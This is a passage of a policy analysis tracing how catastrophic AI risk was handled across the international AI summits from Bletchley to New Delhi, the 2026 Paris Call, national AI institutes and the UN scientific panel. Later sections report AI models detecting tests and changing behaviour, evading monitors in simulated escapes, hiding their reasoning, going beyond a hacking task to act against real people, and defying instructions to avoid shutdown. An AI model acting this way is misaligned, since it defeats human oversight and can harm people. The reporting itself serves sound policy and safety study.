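Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. A spokesperson told the BBC that the decision was based on Britain's own interests and had nothing to do with the United States. Some doubted this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, could not work out which part of the declaration the government disagreed with. Bradley had said before the summit that if the Americans stayed away,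 Britain should seriously consider doing the same. But Britain signed two separate agreements in Paris, one of them on sustainable AI, so it evidently did not share Washington's dislike of the term. Britain could have both objected to the text and wanted to side with the United States, since a government with real objections to a weak text would have found it easier to refuse to sign if the Americans also refused.

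The United States gave no official reason. The Times's report *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* says that the Trump administration opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language and a reference to international frameworks. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

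According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day that Washington had ruled out any mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio repeats this as fact without giving a source. If the report is true and explains the missing words, much of the responsibility for the omissions lies with Washington rather than Paris.

The drafts make that unlikely. The leaked draft of 30 January has no wording on existential risk to object to, and the final statement still refers to UN resolutions and keeps its passage on energy and the environment. So if the Americans made all three demands, France rejected two and had already met the third. The remaining possibility is that France removed a reference to existential risk in the ten days between Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January and the leaked draft. Only an earlier draft could rule this out.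 But the organisers would have given up little by removing it, since their chief, Bouverot, was dismissing such risks as "science fiction".

The refusals also complicate the earlier account of a host's leverage, which depends on delegations fearing blame for a failed summit. Vance seems not to have feared this, and heise online's *AI summit in Paris* reported that the host, France, tried to play down the declaration's value afterwards.

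### Three explanations and the dates

Three things might have pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda between Bletchley and Paris: the larger number of participants, the host's industrial interests, and the change of government in Washington. We would expect each to have changed the wording at a different time and with different members involved.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
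|---|---|---|---|
| States signing, besides the EU | 28 | 27 | 58 |
| Of these, Bletchley signatories | 28 | 25 | 22 |
| Misuse of frontier AI | Yes, with concern about biotechnology | Yes, chemical and biological weapons | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, in more detail | No |
| Dated promise on severe risk | None | Thresholds, before Paris | None |

**Wider participation.** The table fits this explanation, since the wording disappears when the number of states doubles, but only 13 of the Paris signatories were really new. Of the 36 states that signed at Paris but not at Bletchley, 21 were members of the EU, which had signed at Bletchley in its own right, and Mexico and New Zealand had joined at Seoul. The other 13 included Norway, Monaco, the Vatican, Senegal and South Africa. They seem unlikely to have forced loss of control out of the text, particularly since the organisers had a draft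 without it before most delegations reached Paris.

The number of countries attending may have influenced the agenda indirectly. A host that wants a hundred countries to attend will choose themes that appeal to them, and Pouget thought that the biggest worry about AI in many countries was missing out on its benefits. Caroli also believed that the summit's size made consensus much harder. China's behaviour fits this explanation, since it signed the general texts at Bletchley and Paris but not the more specific one at Seoul. But France chose the size of the summit, which suited its aim of attracting investment, so this explanation also leads back to the host's decisions.

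**The host's industrial interests.** This explanation fits the dates best. France had nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. The French commission had published its doubts about extreme risks, and Pouget described the new priorities in July 2024, more than three months before the American election. Mistral's strategy relied on open models, which the French government was promoting. When the summit took place, Transformer complained of endless publicity for Mistral and other French start-ups, and pointed to Mistral's ties to Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

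It is harder to tell how much of this was commercial. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, five years before Mistral existed, as part of a longer French effort to depend less on American technology. A government with no AI industry that sincerely thought extreme risks were hype might have written much the same programme. Pouget said at the time that France would have to convince others it wasn't simply protecting its own companies, and the €109 billion announcement probably made that harder.

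A host's industrial interests do not always displace safety. South Korea is a major chipmaker, and the Seoul ministers' statement includes a recommendation to use low-power AI chips, which the Korean science minister mentioned again in his closing remarks. Yet the Seoul text has the most detailed safety wording of the three. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, and in the UK Government's account the two countries built on Bletchley together. France's co-chair was India, which had its own reasons to prefer a broader agenda. Having a founding member share the drafting may therefore have mattered more than the host's interests, though one case on each side is very little evidence.

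**The change in Washington.** Trump won the presidency in November 2024, after France had chosen the summit's name and priorities, so his victory can't have caused that choice, but it could have removed the main obstacle to it. The Biden administration had strongly supported Bletchley and had signed the promise on thresholds at Seoul. Diplomats from a similar administration might have brought proposals to Paris or made their signature conditional on a stronger paragraph. Instead, within a month of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety and issued one about American dominance, as IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* recounts.

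The change in Washington explains the summit's tone better than it explains the summit's text. European leaders, whose AI Act had been the model for strict regulation, also put competition before safety in Paris, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many others in AI safety had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. They had expected even a host with other interests to respect the process begun at Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration did not oblige a host to do so, and by February 2025 the two governments that had done most to start the process were both out of power.

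## The New Delhi summit and the Paris Call, 2026

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South. The governments there endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "safety". Less than nine months later, France, whose summit statement had omitted both weapons and loss of control, invited a much smaller group to sign a text on the safety of frontier AI. Five governments endorsed both 2026 texts.

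### India's case for a broader summit

The New Delhi programme had three "sutras", or themes (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "chakras", or pillars, each with its own working group. India chaired every group with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. One group dealt with "safe and trusted AI", and the other six covered economic growth and social good, access to AI resources, science, human capital, inclusion, and resilience and efficiency.

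The argument for this programme starts from many countries' lack of affordable connectivity and AI resources. In the declaration, governments call the first a precondition for deploying AI and the second critical for any country that wants to develop its own. A government still working on both may have little use for a summit about models that only a handful of companies can afford to train. Nidhi Singh points out in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a compendium on the summit, that the earlier, safety-oriented meetings had not given priority to such questions.

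Some people in New Delhi argued instead that countries like India should help decide what safety means. New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit* reports that Duddilla Sridhar Babu, a minister in the Indian state of Telangana, said the Global South was already writing safety standards rather than waiting for others to do it. *India AI Summit*, from the Indian think tank CPPR, quotes the view of the working group on safe and trusted AI that there is broad agreement on the principles of responsible AI but too little money, technical support and institutional capacity to apply them. If that is right, spreading the tools for testing models itself contributes to safety, because regulators need them to find out whether a model is dangerous.

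The organisers had critics on both sides. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, wrote that countries of the Global South were still offering their resources, land and populations to help others scale up AI. They thought this bargain was especially stark in the Pax Silica Declaration, the founding text of an alliance the United States organised. On their account, the wider access governments promised in New Delhi may benefit foreign AI companies at least as much as poorer countries. If so, the new priorities came less from listening fairly to those countries than the organisers suggested.

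The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, objected that the organisers had treated safety as one theme among several when the other themes depend on it. It noted that AI models can sometimes detect testing and change their behaviour, so a dangerous model might pass a government's tests. A programme to spread AI through schools or hospitals would face the same risk.

Before the summit, Nicolas Miailhe feared that its seven themes would dilute what began at Bletchley. His group, AI Safety Connect, ran three safety events alongside the summit, including one with the advisory firm DGA Group at the Imperial Hotel, according to LatestLY's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*.

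### How "safe" became "secure"

The names of the seven working groups reappear almost unchanged as headings in the declaration, but "Safe and trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "inclusion for social empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment".

Safety and security overlap, but in AI policy, security usually means protecting systems and people from attackers, such as hackers or terrorists who misuse a model. Safety also covers harm that a system causes without any attacker, including loss of control. A generous reading of the declaration's phrase "potential security aspects" could include biological weapons, but it would be hard to include a model that evades human oversight.

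The new wording predates the last round of diplomacy. The working group still used its old name on 11 December 2025 for an official event, CeRAI, IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025). By 10 February 2026 EU governments had a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), with both new headings and the name "Trusted AI Commons" for the working group's main product. The final version differs only in small points of language, such as "complementarity" for "complimentarily". As in Paris, governments had a nearly finished text more than a week before the summit, and in practice they could only endorse it or decline. However, the cover note describes the draft as "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, which governments may have bargained over.

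The two changes fit the American position in Paris, where the United States had reportedly opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and Vance had set AI safety aside. The New Delhi Declaration uses neither word and does not mention the United Nations. Its endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States and Britain both endorsed the text this time.

This evidence is all circumstantial. India may have dropped the words to win an American signature without anyone asking it to, much as New Haven's mayor may have avoided proposing anything the citizens' commission would dislike. It may also have preferred the new words for its own reasons. An earlier draft with the old headings, or a delegation's written comments, would help establish why the wording changed.

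The declaration's seven thematic sections contain about 630 words, of which "Secure and Trusted AI" has 102, or 16%. An equal share would be 14%, and only the section on AI resources is longer. Dilution can explain why the subject shrank from the whole of the founders' joint programme to one of seven sections, but not why that section contains neither "safety" nor "risk", since the drafters had room for both words.

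The number of endorsers may have made demanding language hard to keep in any case. The endorsers listed on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A text that all of them can accept is unlikely to contain demanding commitments. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the endorsed text, which is about 890 words long.

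### What came out of the working group

Some work on safety continued, although the word had largely disappeared from the declaration. CPPR describes the Trusted AI Commons as an open repository of technical resources for AI safety, including benchmarks, auditing instruments and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The group also produced a guidance note. The Carnegie Endowment presented an interview with Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who co-chaired the group, as a correction to the belief that India had left safety and frontier risks behind.

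This work's coverage of catastrophic risk is less clear. The organisers of the December event wanted AI to be "technically reliable and socially safe, responsible, and trustworthy". That aim covers both a biased lending model and a model that copies itself to escape shutdown, and a repository of tests can address either problem. The Commons is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige any government or company to test for severe risks. Even if the drafters had kept "safe" in the heading, the word might not have meant what it did at Bletchley.

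The declaration contains no specific request to AI companies. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments during the summit. Like the Seoul pledges, these were separate from the governments' declaration.

### France returns to safety

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty people, some by video, to discuss the safety of the most advanced models. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), they included the leaders of eight other countries, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and the heads of seven AI companies. Macron said that AI was advancing rapidly and posed "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

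The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. So did four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's research group, LawZero, and Miailhe's AI Safety Connect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

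The official lists differ on which governments signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, for a total of nine. Those nine are exactly the countries whose leaders attended, so Dutch officials may have copied a list of participants. Stanciuc, writing later the same day, still counted six. If six is right, Britain, which convened the Bletchley summit, attended but did not sign.

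The signatories promise a "particular focus" on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risk from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Neither appeared in the Paris statement of February 2025.

France had the same president and much the same industrial interests on both occasions, and Mistral signed the Call. A host's commercial interests alone therefore can't be enough to push catastrophic risk off an agenda. The November 2026 meeting was small, and the Call could go ahead without American or Chinese consent, so reluctant governments could no longer block an agreement. Twenty-one months of progress in AI may also have changed French minds, and Macron's remarks suggest that they did. Because both changes happened together, nobody can tell from this case how much each contributed.

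French priorities are still visible in the text. The signatories say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", which was also Macron's argument for regulation in 2025. They also want to address the removal of a model's safeguards while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, in which developers release models for anyone to download and modify. The Call therefore shows that a host can pursue its own interests and still put severe risks at the centre of a text.

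Apart from Bahrain, every government on the Canadian list had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February. Their signatures there were evidently a poor guide to what they would agree to with a different group. The same caution applies to the other endorsers, since some may care about frontier risk and others not at all.

### What the signatories promised

The Call has three parts. The first commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and test results. The repository is close to the Trusted AI Commons, with the important addition of test results.

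The second part, on responsibility, commits signatories to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, so the commitment is only as strong as each country's rules. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by independent experts where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices".

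Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down their models, which is the firmest commitment in the Call. The promise covers training and internal use, so it would apply even to unreleased models. But it is limited to operations within the developer's control, and a company that has released a model's weights can't switch off the copies that other people have downloaded.

The third part covers warnings. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Governments do commit to secure channels for whistleblowers who want to report systemic risks.

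The French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted the absence of shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because the Call contains neither the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul to work on nor a new date for producing them.

The Call's defenders could reply that the only alternative was no text on severe risks at all, even if this one is weak. The Call commits Anthropic and OpenAI by name to shutdown mechanisms, and it remains open to new endorsements. But no Chinese developer has endorsed it, and neither has Google or Meta, so its commitments don't cover a large part of frontier development.

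### What a word count can tell

The New Delhi Declaration and the Paris Call are almost the same length in English, which makes them easy to compare. The counts below exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories, but include plurals and compounds such as "risk-assessment". The Paris counts are based on the Dutch government's copy.

| | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
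|---|---|---|
| Length | about 890 words | about 880 words |
| "safety" | 0 | 4 (4.5 per 1,000 words) |
| "risk" | 0 | 13 (14.8 per 1,000) |
| "catastroph-" | 0 | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 10 (11.2 per 1,000) | 0 |

The New Delhi text never uses the word "risk", which is so ordinary in writing about AI that the drafters would almost have had to avoid it on purpose. The difference between 0 and 13 uses is also too large to be an accident of style. As a result, none of the endorsers can later quote a sentence about risk to the others.

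Smaller differences mean little, because one extra mention in a text this short adds more than one per thousand words. Of the Call's four uses of "safety", one is in the name of the Seoul commitments and another is in a clause on the benefits of open-weight models.

The row for "catastroph-" is misleading. It shows no difference between the two texts and sets both apart from the Bletchley Declaration, which contains "catastrophic". But the Call explicitly discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A search for one keyword detects only word choice, and a government can drop an alarming adjective while still addressing the subject.

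Translation adds a further problem. The French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026), has only "sécurité" where the English has "safety and security", because the French word can mean either. New Delhi's change from "safe" to "secure" could therefore be hard to see in a French version. The English copies also differ. In the French and Dutch governments' versions, the signatories want immediate results in "verification", but the Canadian version omits the word. Verification means checking whether others keep their promises, so that word matters more than several mentions of "risk".

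Counts also can't measure how firm a commitment is or whether anyone carries it out. "We commit to disclose known risks" and "we recognize that risks exist" count the same.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists two priorities, which are using AI for prosperity and progress for all and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but it describes the use of AI rather than the models. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the second priority in French as reliable and responsible development and use, without a separate word for "safe".

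The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, and it expects the event to cost nearly 6 million francs. It has also ruled that sponsors may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. This rule directly guards against agenda capture by wealthy partners through sponsorship, but it does not limit the host's own control of the agenda.

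Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department leads the summit preparations, said in July 2026 that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal". La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Rösti also wants the summit to take up developing countries' participation in AI. That would continue New Delhi's agenda more than Bletchley's.

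The Swiss government chose its priorities in August 2026, three months before the Paris Call. It could still put severe risks on the programme, or invite the Call's signatories to report in Geneva on what they have done. Unlike the companies that made pledges at Seoul, the signatories have no obligations to the next summit.

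## The safety institutes, the scientific report and the UN panel

Much of the work on catastrophic risk happens between summits, in government institutes that test AI models and among scientists who review the evidence for governments. In 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the international network they belong to each dropped "safety" from its name. If their work on catastrophic risk shrank too, the change should be visible in the topics they study.

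### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. On 14 February 2025, four days after the Paris summit opened, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

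All of these involve somebody with bad intentions, which fits the usual distinction between security and safety. But in a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said that Britain must not ignore such risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

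Britain openly dropped bias as a topic. The government stressed that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Fortune (2025). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle insisted that its work would not change. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

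If Hogarth was right, the institute gave up little that it had been doing. People who worry about biased AI still lost the chance that a government testing body would take up the subject. A few days after governments in Paris left out weapons and loss of control, Britain kept the severe risks and dropped bias, a present harm. The institute did not narrow its work to catastrophe, because Kyle's list includes fraud, which is serious but not catastrophic in the sense used here. Moving staff time from weapons to fraud would be dilution, even though fraud fits the institute's new name.

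The institute's publications suggest that this has not happened. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) brought together two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It covered cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and AI's influence on people, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Autonomous behaviour belongs to the loss-of-control half of the Bletchley agenda, the half that the institute's new name seems to leave out.

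In May 2026, its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues explored the subject further in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, NGOs and universities to assess how oversight of AI might change. They divided oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

Measurements of how well AI agents can be monitored were published on 2 December 2026. Developers increasingly use one AI model to watch another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. They tracked the properties this depends on in pre-release tests of frontier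 models, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

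In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents it had given internet access for a hacking test had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and could resume most of the paused evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

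The British institute kept working on loss of control, although its new name would normally exclude the subject. This work is unlikely to be left over from the old programme, because the monitoring study appeared almost 22 months after the renaming and uses recent tests.

### The American institute

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as MeriTalk reported.

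CAISI stayed inside the federal standards agency, NIST, and became the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST (2025). Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) also lists the jobs of investigating foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and guarding against burdensome regulation abroad.

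This remit keeps almost all of the misuse half of the Bletchley agenda. Loss of control is missing from the examples, although "such as" leaves room for it. Whether it is covered depends largely on what officials accept as a demonstration. A tester can show that a model gives useful help with a pathogen without anyone releasing one. For loss of control, the comparable evidence would be a laboratory test in which a model disobeys instructions in order to avoid being shut down, which researchers have already observed. If officials insisted on seeing the harm itself, they could not call the risk demonstrable until it was too late to prevent that harm.

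Resisting foreign regulation is a new kind of task for a testing body. If CAISI found a serious danger in an American model, the finding could strengthen another government's case for the rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. An elected government may give its agency new duties, and this need not affect the quality of the tests. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties.

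Less published work is available to test that view in the United States than in Britain. NIST points to CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in which a computer runs and scores a standard set of questions or tasks. Good guidance would improve a test of customer service as much as a test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons. The American remit kept severe misuse, but the status of loss of control is uncertain.

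### The network of institutes

The two institutes also belong to an international network founded in November 2024, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. On 8 December 2025 (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025), the network announced that it had changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator.

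Officials attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network now wants to strengthen the science of evaluation to, in the AI Security Institute's words, "build trust and support confident adoption". Macron had justified regulation in the same way in Paris.

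The network has only ten members, so an influx of newcomers can't explain the change. But a shared name, like a summit declaration, has to be acceptable to even the least willing member. By December 2025 the American and British institutes had both already dropped the word "safety", and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that preceded the announcement. NIST says the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts. These facts make American influence plausible but don't prove it, since Britain may have had no objection to the change.

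There is also a good argument for the new focus, since nobody could apply the severe-risk thresholds discussed at Seoul without a reliable way to measure whether a model had crossed them. Better measurement could therefore do more for safety than another declaration. The network later met again in Seoul and published a document on best practice, which the AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Whether such guidance reduces catastrophic risk, however, depends on which tests the network's members choose to run.

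### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has kept its name and its subject. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it as a review of the scientific evidence, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it throughout. More than 70 experts contributed to the 2024 interim edition, including 32 government nominees and 26 senior advisers, according to Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition, in 2025, involved 100 experts, with representatives of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

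Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The nominees could advise, but the independent experts had full discretion over the report's content. The interim edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), states that its chair had "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

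Scientists control the report's drafting. No government has to consent to a paragraph on loss of control, so its survival does not depend on how many countries are involved. In exchange, the experts make no policy recommendations, and governments can take part without making any commitments. The arrangement also gives the chair, Bengio, a great deal of influence, and he is well known for his worries about catastrophic risk. However, the many contributors hold a range of views, which limits how far any one person could tilt the result.

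The report has always covered more than catastrophe. Bengio said the interim edition covered biased and toxic output, disinformation, national security, economic disruption and the environment as well as loss of control. When he presented the 2025 edition in Paris, Free Malaysia Today ran the headline *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The 2026 edition, which has 220 pages and 1,451 references, finds a widening gap between what AI can do and the safeguards available, according to an analysis of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It came out on 3 February, less than two weeks before the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration never mentions risk.

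### The UN's scientific panel

In 2025 a single UN General Assembly resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts to the panel for three years. They come from all of the UN's regional groups and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the safety working group for the New Delhi summit, is also a member.

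The resolution restricts both bodies to non-military matters. The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse of AI. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel assesses evidence and may not prescribe policy.

The experts on the United Nations panel, who come from every region of the world, wrote their first assessment in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It mentions inexperienced people using AI for cyberattacks or in biotechnology, and the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It adds that AI systems in laboratories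 have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel agreed on wording about control that governments had left out of both the Paris and the New Delhi texts.

Their report covers the subject only briefly, however. The panel divides its findings into seven domains, one of which covers both security and the environment. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice in about forty pages, though loss of control comes up several more times. The most detailed passage on a severe risk is a two-page box on hacking, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. When Mozilla used advanced models to look for weaknesses in its Firefox browser, it went from fixing some 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. An attacker could use the same ability to find weaknesses first.

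The panel's plans are more worrying for anyone who puts catastrophic risk first. It intends to issue shorter briefs on pressing issues such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, and possibly on sectors such as space, the courts and financial markets. The list isn't exhaustive, but it omits loss of control and biological weapons. The panel does include malicious use of chemical and biological technologies among its seven examples of gaps in the evidence, and considers the actual extent of that risk poorly understood, which seems a good reason to commission a brief on it.

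The panel's breadth also helped it learn about safety problems that a narrower group could easily have missed. AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. A scam in East Africa, for example, might rely on mobile payments and a local language. Translation can also be dangerous. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a machine translated intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. An institute that tested models only in English would miss these faults, and someone with a dangerous request could make it in another language.

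The panel's members also cite the older International AI Safety Report when they explain alignment problems and what they call the evidence dilemma. In this dilemma, governments must either act on incomplete evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. A small group's work on severe risks thus reached a much larger group through the scientific literature, without any government having to insist on it.

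### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, almost twice as many as endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The General Assembly asked the Dialogue to discuss international cooperation aimed at using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals and "closing the digital divides between and within countries", according to the mandate quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Neither aim requires discussion of catastrophic risk.

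The panel had an hour for its report on the first morning, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments and other participants then had three hours under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all". Speakers could raise dangers during that session, although its title referred only to benefits.

The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. According to CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, recurring themes in their summary included capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children, international cooperation and the divides between countries. CADE does not list catastrophic risk among them.

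The interviews in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) help explain why. Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users. Tammsaar's worst case was the fear in developing countries that AI will leave them so far behind that they can never catch up. Both men described an irreversible loss, but the second may well seem closer to a country without reliable internet access. The panel reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, have no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

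The Dialogue's founding resolution never made catastrophic risk a priority, so the Dialogue did not exactly drop it. Participants discussed the subject for an hour before a far larger audience than Bletchley had, but it barely appeared among the main themes afterwards.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

When the panel launched its report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). On 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called on UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

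The Barbados meeting is evidence that the Global South does not have to choose between safety and access. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The same participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The resulting Bridgetown Call to Action has "AI Safety" in its title, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) singles out its request for more investment in the Global South.

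The next day Guterres took the proposal to the UN Security Council. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and wanted governments to use the panel and the Dialogue to establish them. He also called the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That danger is military, so the two bodies he recommended may not address it.

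Governments have not agreed to his deadline, and his term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to press them on it. The panel's next annual report will at least give them an occasion to discuss it. Mila (2026), the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, says the report is due at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That leaves about six months before the end of the year.

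### Where the subject survived

| Body | Severe misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Kept | Kept, with major studies in 2026 |
| American institute | Kept | Not named in its new remit |
| Network of institutes | Depends on what members test | Depends on what members test |
| International AI Safety Report | Kept | Kept |
| UN panel | Covered, outside the military | Covered, but no brief announced |
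| Global Dialogue | Not part of its stated purpose | Not part of its stated purpose |

Catastrophic risk received the most attention where specialists decide what to study or write, and the least where many governments had to agree on common themes. Renaming the institutes reduced that attention much less than the new names suggest. Recent events may partly explain this, because an institute whose own test agents have acted against real people has an obvious reason to study control regardless of its name.

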